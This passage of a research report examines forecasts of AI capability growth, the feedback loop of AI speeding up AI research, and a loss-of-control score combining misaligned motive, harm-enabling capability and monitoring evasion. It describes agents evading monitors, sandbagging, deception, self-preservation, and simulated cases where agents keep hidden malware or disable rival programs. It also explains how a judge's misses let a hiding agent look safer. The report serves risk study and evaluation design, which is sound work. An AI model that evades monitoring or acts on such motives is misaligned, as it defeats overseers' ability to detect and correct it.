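| 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark rate, but the 80% time horizon hardly changed. The fitted curve became flatter, so the rate depends heavily on the threshold. This is a rough calculation with two points per month, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. The tasks that staff give to agents have probably also changed since March.

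Naam's more detailed analysis also gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks, and nine minutes for Google. The time horizons inferred from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam concludes that the well-known charts mislead people about present abilities and future growth, and that the gap is widening.

METR would accept part of this criticism, since it has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that its human times come from people who work more slowly because they lack an employee's background knowledge. A constant 33-fold gap would not change the growth rate. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more serious, because if he is right, no fixed correction can turn a benchmark trend into a forecast of real work.

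For a catastrophic risk model, the better rate depends on the parameter. Breaking into a computer system resembles a benchmark task because the agent can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked and can try again. Staying hidden inside a company for months is more like OpenAI's research work because feedback is slow and unclear. It also requires a success rate well above 50%, since the agent must not make mistakes. Using METR's doubling time for both parameters would probably overstate how fast the ability to stay hidden is growing.

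### How well have past forecasts done?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her guess because growth might have sped up.

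Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". However, nobody can grade the forecast properly, because most of Cotra's range lies above 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably.

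The AI Futures Project made a bolder forecast in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. That August, a forum commenter, tdko, compared the forecast with GPT-5. The scenario's curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The scenario also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August, but the best score so far was about 75%. tdko considered this strong evidence against the accelerating curve.

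By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% in early 2026. On this measure, the scenario was only a few months early, and the evidence against it in August was weaker than it looked. Naam instead judges the scenario by real research tasks, and finds that it overstates their length by a factor of more than 100. Both verdicts are defensible, so a forecaster who wants a fair grade has to name the benchmark, threshold and scoring rules in advance, and choose a test that will still work on the date of the forecast.

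Broader panels have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters about AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These cases are a reason to use the recent rate of benchmark growth as the main projection and the long-run trend since 2019 as a cautious one. They are too few, and too closely related, to show how often such projections will fail.

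### Can anyone predict when a specific ability will appear?

Risk modelers usually need to know when an agent will be able to defeat a particular kind of monitoring or complete a particular step of an attack, rather than its general capability score. A steadily rising average can hide sudden changes in such abilities. Suppose an index averages ten abilities, and each month one of them jumps from 0% to 100%. The index rises by ten points a month, but nobody can tell from it which ability will jump next.

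Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone in 2013 might have used a chart of speech recognition scores to predict the scores for 2015, but could not have used it to predict that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

Current systems are just as uneven. An average over three kinds of task in OpenAI's data would describe none of them well, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

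METR's latest results show a similar split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The rate of improvement on coding tasks gives little idea of when models will get better at work that requires judgement, partly because companies can train models on coding problems that a program grades, but have no comparable way to grade research ideas.

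A forecast can also fail even when it tracks the right ability. A model's *no-CoT* time horizon measures how long a task it can do without writing out a chain of thought, which many monitoring systems read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes from a team that had projected that this horizon would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, then did far better than earlier models on tasks that require several reasoning steps in sequence. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the team's 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the team now needs longer tasks to measure its time horizon.

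If the invented company had used that projection to decide how long it could rely on reading its agent's reasoning, it would have planned for gradual change over several years, and a single new model would have made that plan outdated. Testing each new version directly for the ability before giving it more access would have caught the jump. The general growth rate is still useful for deciding how often to run such tests and how large a safety margin to leave between them.

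## Can the feedback from AI to AI research be estimated before it speeds up progress?

A trend fitted to past models will give forecasts that are too low if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which let a company train a stronger model on the same chips. That model then helps find the next improvement.

Some feedback already exists. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a Google DeepMind AI agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Feedback that weak hardly matters, so a risk model needs an estimate of how strong the feedback is and how fast it is strengthening.

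### When does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the loop with three main variables:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute (computing power) as before, A has doubled.
- Ȧ is the amount that researchers add to A in a given time.
- C is AI capability, which depends on A and on the compute used for training.

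A affects Ȧ in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. The other effect runs through the loop, because a higher A raises C and more capable AI finds improvements faster. AI progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and compute held fixed, if

(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of C to A) × (elasticity of Ȧ to C) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is Ȧ/A. If doubling A exactly doubles Ȧ, that rate stays the same.

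The table shows three invented cases. In all of them, the direct elasticity is 0.4, a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and the first doubling of A takes eight months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports roughly that rate for language models between 2012 and 2023.

| Elasticity of Ȧ to C | Total | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
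|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 8 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |

If the feedback parameter is below 1, progress continues but slows down. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A modest change in one elasticity is enough to move the parameter from below 1 to above 1.

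If the total stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would occur within about five years, so the total has to fall at some point. It might fall soon if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, but making it a hundred times cheaper raises efficiency only 1.98-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

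Full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration either. In this model, progress by automated researchers could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the researchers' abilities. The mathematician I. J. Good took a different view in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### How close is the loop to the threshold?

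To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one quantity, research effort (R). The condition then becomes

return to research × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

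| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | A 2024 estimate for the first stage of language model training |
| Growth of research effort | 3× a year | Staff numbers at AI companies (2–3× a year) and the world's AI chips (3.3× a year) |
| Return to research | 1 | log 3 / log 3 |
| Elasticity of C to A | 6.5 | Rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as training compute grows |
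| Elasticity of R to C | Unknown | Almost no data |

The unknown elasticity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Given how the paper scales capability, one more ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

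For comparison, the paper roughly estimates the actual gain per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. At 15% per point, the engineers would have reported a more than ninefold gain.

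The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and the survey accompanied a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over 16 points. Research also needs compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises the total by about 60%, or 3% a point.

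The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the paper cites several estimates of that rate. The other inputs stay the same throughout this table.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (first training stage, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
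| 3.5× (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, even a gain of 9% per point would be enough. An error in the estimated growth of research effort could instead raise the threshold. If effort has grown fivefold a year because companies now run so many AI agents, the threshold rises from 15% to about 23%.

The value of 6.5 is based on assuming that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. The paper cites evidence against this assumption. Algorithms seem to have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some gains may therefore appear only if companies keep building larger models, in which case software alone would accelerate progress less than the formula implies.

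Another formula in the paper doesn't need the staff survey. It estimates the elasticity by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3, so the elasticity could reach 0.15 only if a company spent at least half of its research budget on running AI.

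No company publishes the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that this share had grown 100-fold in six months. It must therefore have been 1% or less at the start, but it could now be 5% or 80%.

In METR's research note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence leans towards a feedback loop that does not yet sustain itself, but it does not support a precise estimate of how far the loop is from that threshold.

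### Which numbers could companies publish?

AI companies could supply much of what is missing from their own accounts and records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for:

- the training compute of models since 2024, to measure how fast algorithms are improving
- total research spending, with a price index to correct for cheaper chips and higher wages
- how that spending divides between researchers, data, experiments and running AI models
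- the share of technical advances that AI systems produce
- AI agents' results on real problems in training language models
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute to see which one limits their progress. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

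Outsiders can measure small parts of this feedback. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per run. This suggests that they had run out of easy ideas and that spending more on the same agents would not have replaced human researchers. However, the experiment covers only one task on a small model, and the curve of the agents' progress against spending comes from a single run.

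### What if AI did all of the research?

The calibration concerns AI that assists human researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts later, when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The compute available for research then stays constant, and a simulation calculates how fast software improves. The main inputs are:

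| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up, until software nears its limits. The simulation gives roughly a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten do.

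Those results depend mostly on the first input, the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under Forethought's assumptions, the initial speed-up has a 60% probability of being at least 6×. Ten years of progress in one year requires a 20× speed-up, and the probability of exceeding that is 17%. The simulation's results before rounding are almost the same, at 57% and 18%.

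The other inputs matter more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, about twice what the initial speed-up alone would give.

The estimate of the initial speed-up relies on judgement. Five AI researchers' estimates of how much such a system would speed up overall progress ranged from 2× to 20×. Their average corresponds to a 10× speed-up for software. Other methods gave values from 5× to 417×, and they varied partly because the methods assumed AI of different abilities. Forethought chose 8× as a cautious median, since weaker AI systems might already have found the easier improvements.

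The estimate of r starts from data and then goes through five adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the first training stage, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
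| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment multiplies r by 2, a compromise between small experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, at which progress would not accelerate, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

Direct estimates of r for other kinds of software also lie on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts r at 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. Stockfish has the best data because its developers record every change and test. The estimates for computer vision and three other fields were above 1, but not significantly.

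The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Forethought compares the compute needed to train such an AI with a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, then guesses how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could be. The guesses for separate improvements combined to give a factor as high as 10¹⁴, which seemed too high, so Forethought reduced the upper end to 10¹⁰.

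Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation is useful for showing how changing one assumption would affect the forecast, but its 60% figure is a judgement, and risk modellers should treat it as one.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of compute?

AI systems could greatly increase the amount of thinking that goes into research without adding any chips. Progress can continue if researchers can replace large experiments with better ideas and small tests. But if every idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

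Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. A value above 1 means one input can largely replace the other, and a value near 0 means they are needed in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for compute and staff using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

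They estimated σ = 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and σ = −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments at the scale of a leading model that the compute could run. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company then seems very willing to replace labour with compute. But suppose its largest models also need 100 times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company still buys the same number per researcher, so it seems unable to do without them.

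Which answer is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, and the dataset cannot settle this. The researchers also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio actually changed.

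The choice strongly affects the forecast. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu think software alone could plausibly produce explosive growth. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Forethought's simulation assumes σ is exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed supply of chips can run more experiments over time. This weakens the objection if researchers keep experimenting on models of the same capability, but less so if they need models as capable as the latest one. Randomly assigning compute to research teams would test the objection much better than further analysis of company accounts.

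### What do the companies measure?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. The companies collect that evidence themselves and choose what to release.

Anthropic tests whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. This is close to what a risk model needs, but the result is hard to interpret. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up on Anthropic's own capability index is too imprecise to show whether the speed-up is twofold. Progress can also double in speed without help from AI, because a company buys more chips or hires more people.

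Anthropic's index of research led by Claude measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude still worked under human supervision.

AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project's time, and AI makes it four times faster. If the other 40% takes as long as before, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times faster.

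In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. One of OpenAI's measures is its agents' success rate on real research tasks, which at least doubled between March and October. The company also reports 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

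METR (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty judging their own productivity. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Mythos Preview.

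Each of these figures describes either one link in the loop or progress as a whole. None is an estimate of the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues need, although Anthropic and OpenAI could calculate one by combining their productivity and spending data.

### Could anyone see the threshold coming?

Waiting for progress to double in speed would give a late warning. In the earlier example with a total elasticity of 1.2, the speed doubles only after five doublings of algorithmic efficiency, about two and a half years after the loop has become self-sustaining. The second doubling in speed takes half as long as the first, and the third takes half as long as the second.

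Measuring the elasticity directly could give an earlier warning, but only if the estimate is recent. The 9% is an average over 16 ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Gains of 5% for each of the first 12 points and 22% for each of the last four would also multiply to a factor of about four. In that case, the latest gains per point would already be well above the 15% threshold, even though the average was safely below it.

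A company could look at only the latest point by giving some of its researchers Opus 4.7 and others Opus 4.8. But the difference between a 9% gain and a 15% gain is small compared with the differences between people. If researchers' output typically varies by half the average, each group would need about 1,100 people to distinguish the two gains reliably. With models eight points apart, a few dozen people would be enough, because the company would be distinguishing a twofold gain from a threefold one. But eight points take about seven months at the recent public rate, so the result would again be an average over a period in which the elasticity may have changed.

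Repeated trials could show whether the gain per point is rising, and a company could extrapolate the trend towards the threshold. If the measured gain rose from 3% to 6% and then to 12%, the company would have good reason to prepare, even though the threshold might be anywhere from 7% to 23%. However, a single new model that removed a bottleneck, for example by being good at choosing research questions, could push the gain above the threshold between two trials.

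The company that tests its agent every six months would be safer scheduling tests by capability instead of by date. If it tested after every four points on its internal index, an acceleration would bring the next test forward. This fails once progress outpaces testing, unless the company stops to let the tests catch up. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, four points take seven weeks. If that pace quadrupled, they would take less than two weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

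## Do separate tests combine into a valid measure of loss-of-control risk?

A company that tests its agent each time its capabilities increase soon has dozens of scores, for things such as hacking, deception, flattery and recognising when it is being tested. Some scores will have risen since the last version and others fallen, and somebody has to decide whether the new agent is more dangerous overall.

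Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combine such scores into one number. They borrow from criminology the idea that people do harm when they have a motive, the ability and weak supervision at the same time. Their loss-of-control (LoC) score is

LoC = M × C × E

where M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is monitoring evasion. Each lies between 0 and 1, so a model that scores near zero on one factor gets a low total however high the other two are.

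| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) | 10 |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear harm | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

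Task scores are averaged within each aspect, and aspect scores are then averaged within each factor. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would get 0.12, the product of the three. The models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

They then compared the score with behaviour in a simulation. They wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent works in a sealed environment and has a chance to do something harmful, such as extending its own abilities without permission or shutting down a competing program. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, making 400 cases. Another model, GPT-4.1, monitors the agent. A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the harmful action and the monitor misses it.

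The LoC score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 across 13 models. Huang and colleagues also predicted how each model would do in each scenario, using only the three aspects that the scenario involves. The correlation was 0.57 for those 260 pairs. The scores therefore account for about 71% of the variation between models and 32% of the variation between pairs.

Huang and colleagues say that capability alone cannot explain the risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capability scores, but loss of control occurs more readily with Gemini in the simulation. They attribute this to a difference in monitoring evasion.

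### How much does a correlation of 0.84 show?

Thirteen models are few. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r from n models, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.22 and its standard error is 0.32. Converting the ends of the range back gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. At the lower end, the score would account for less than 30% of the variation between models.

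Even this interval is valid only if the 13 models are independent, but five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Models from one company share data and training methods, so they probably have similar scores and failure rates. If each of the eight companies counted only once, the interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.97. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by resampling whole families of models instead of single models.

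The correlation of 0.57, however, may be too low. Each of those failure rates comes from only 20 cases, so if the true rate were 30%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Such random errors weaken the measured correlation.

A more serious gap is that Huang and colleagues do not report how well capability alone predicts failure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini show that capability isn't the only factor, but two models aren't enough to show that the full score predicts failure better than capability does. Capability is an obvious alternative predictor because Ren and colleagues had already found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. If capability alone had a correlation of 0.70, thirteen models would probably be too few to establish that the full score's 0.84 is a real improvement.

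### Did the simulation test the score independently?

The researchers built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, then used those same aspects to predict the result. This design makes sense for checking whether short tests predict long ones, but it gives weaker evidence that the score would predict kinds of failure nobody had in mind when choosing the 13 aspects.

The prompts in the simulation also often supply the motive. In one published case, the prompt instructs the agent to keep a hidden copy of a malware sample that it is supposed to destroy. Compliance is useful evidence that the agent will follow a bad instruction, but it does not show that the agent has a goal of its own. Some models may be more likely than others to play whatever role a prompt gives them. This tendency could raise both their motive scores and their failure rates, producing a high correlation between the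 two without any misaligned motive.

GPT-4.1 is both the monitor in the experiment and the judge that later decides whether the agent did the harmful thing. As judge, it has the advantage of being able to look for specific suspicious actions and inspect the environment. But if it misses a subtle harmful action in both roles, the case counts as safe, so an agent that hides its misbehaviour better can look safer. Suppose two agents each misbehave in half of all cases. The monitor misses 60% of the first agent's misbehaviour and the judge later finds all of it, so the measured failure rate is 30%. The monitor misses all of the second agent's misbehaviour, but the judge finds only 40% of it, so the measured failure rate is 20%.

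Huang and colleagues' best evidence that the score identifies causes comes from trying to reduce failures. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases. Fine-tuning it on the three motive aspects where it scored above 0.3 lowered this to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Training on all five motive aspects also gave 25% but did more damage to its other skills, so the scores did show where training would help. However, the comparison covered only one model and did not include the same amount of ordinary safety training, which might have worked as well. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from the model lowered the failure rate only from 32% to 30%, which may be chance.

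### Is the score a probability?

The formula looks like the chains of conditional probabilities in other risk models, but its inputs are not conditional probabilities. M averages measures such as the share of questions on which a model sides with the user and the share of choices in which it favors an AI over a person. C includes the percentage of correct answers on a science quiz. Multiplying these averages produces an index, and an index of 0.1 need not correspond to a 10% chance of any outcome. No model scored above 0.17, while Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases.

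The study's correlation of 0.84 shows that models with higher scores tend to fail more often, but not how often they fail. It would still be 0.84 if every failure rate had been ten times lower.

Averaging can also hide the motive that matters. A model that scores 0.9 on self-preservation and 0.1 on each of the other four motives has an average of 0.26, the same as a model that scores 0.26 on all five. The first model could be much more dangerous if it faced replacement.

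Some experimental evidence supports multiplying. Over 1,200 runs, Ying and colleagues varied whether the agent's constraints had weakened and whether a harmful action was possible. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that control failed in 55% of runs when both conditions were present, and in 0%, 0% and 9.33% of runs in the other three combinations. If the effects were additive, control would have failed in about 9% of runs with both conditions present.

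However, the LoC score includes neither of those conditions. An agent gets the same score whether it runs in an isolated environment or has the passwords to a company's servers. Bengio and colleagues count the deployment environment as a separate condition for loss of control, so a risk model that used the LoC score would need a further factor for opportunity.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication leaves out finer interactions between motive, capability and evasion, that simulations are not real losses of control, and that the tasks will need updating as agents gain new tools. They suggest using the score to decide which systems and scenarios to examine more closely. The evidence supports that use much better than it supports using the score in a risk calculation.

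### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Comparing tests is one way to assess construct validity. Two tests of the same property should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and they should agree less with tests of other properties, which they call discriminant validity. If two tests of deception rank models in unrelated orders, at least one is measuring something else, or "deception" covers several properties.

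Desai and colleagues made these comparisons with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Even a single dataset may measure several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined a benchmark of harmful requests and found that several underlying dimensions predicted models' responses far better than one did.

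In the LoC score, 22 of the 29 tasks, including all ten on motive, are questions and answers. If format has a strong effect, part of each score may reflect how a model handles questionnaires. One motive task also counts requests for clarification as curiosity beyond the assigned task, even when the user's request is ambiguous. A careful assistant that checks what the user meant would therefore get a higher score for misaligned motive.

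*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a proxy of a proxy. Researchers turn an abstract idea such as power-seeking into a set of prompts, then turn the answers into a number. Each step can lose part of the original idea. Huang and colleagues could partly check for this loss with their existing data, since most aspects have two or three tasks. If the two tests of power-seeking ranked the 13 models in very different orders, there would be little reason to average them.

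### How good is the evidence behind each property?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that risk models treat as relevant to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently graded each study's construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers the whole property or only part of it) and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The majority vote determined the final grade.

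| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative (two studies that disagree) |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Goal misgeneralisation means a model learns an unintended goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training. The review calls loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a low estimate of the risk. A property could be almost certain to exist and still get this verdict if all the experiments on it were artificial.

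No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. For example, most deception studies gave the model a goal or strongly nudged it towards deceiving, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would deceive unprompted.

The grades are judgements, and all three reviewers agreed on 60% of them, but nearly four in five individual ratings were "proceed with caution", which makes agreement more likely. Uuk and colleagues checked how the verdicts would change with stricter or more lenient graders. Strategic deception, with seven assessments, stayed at least weakly plausible at every level of strictness they tested. Situational awareness ranged from highly implausible to weakly plausible, so its verdict depends more on the graders than on the experiments.

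The evidence also ends in mid-2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, their highest score for any aspect of evasion. That score doesn't simply overturn the older verdict, because one of the two tasks behind the score adapts a dataset that Uuk and colleagues had questioned. Scores on that dataset rise with general knowledge, so it may partly measure how much a model knows. The other task, in which an agent must spot the monitoring in its environment, doesn't have that problem.

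Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because "no validated model specifies how they combine". The properties are necessary ingredients in the risk models, but nobody has shown that having all of them is enough. They may also depend on one another. For example, sandbagging may require situational awareness, because a model that can't tell when it is being tested can hardly underperform only on tests. Huang and colleagues put both in the same factor and average them, so a model with excellent awareness and no sandbagging can get the same score as one with a moderate amount of each.

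Responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, according to the review. This is convincing for real-world consequences, since no one should release an agent to see whether it can spread across the internet. It is less convincing for what the agent sees, because tests like the UK AI Security Institute's realistic environment and OpenAI's replayed coding sessions can make the situation realistic while keeping the effects fake. Researchers have therefore probably not reached the limit of external validity yet.

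### Why does the number of attempts matter?

Suppose two laboratories each report that an agent broke its limits in 10% of runs. The first allowed 10 attempts per run and the second allowed 100. If every attempt within a run carries the same risk, the risk per attempt is about 1% in the first laboratory and 0.1% in the second. A risk model that treated the two results as equal would be wrong about the risk per attempt by a factor of ten.

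The two laboratories should compare hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already. Doctors use hazard rates because every patient eventually dies, so the useful number is a living patient's chance of dying this year. For an AI agent, the rate can be per hour, per job or per attempt, but it needs a unit.

Bouke applies this to agents. At each attempt, an agent may finish its task properly, stop safely (for example by telling a person that the task is impossible), break out of its approved limits, or carry on. Finishing, stopping and breaking out compete, because whichever comes first ends the run. If the chances stay constant, the probability of a breach within K attempts is

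F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

where e is the chance of a breach at each attempt and h is the chance that the attempt ends the run in any of the three ways. The table uses invented values for an agent with an impossible task and a 1% chance of a breach per attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Agent never stops by itself | Agent has a 4% chance of stopping at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
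| 10 | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 20% |

Short tests would hardly distinguish the two agents, though one is far more dangerous on long jobs. By the same formula, if the company accepts at most a 5% chance of a breach per task, it can allow only five attempts, even for the agent that sometimes stops. Real hazards may not stay constant, since an agent learns from its failures and may behave differently when it can detect that few attempts remain.

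Bouke also splits the hazard itself:

e = a × b

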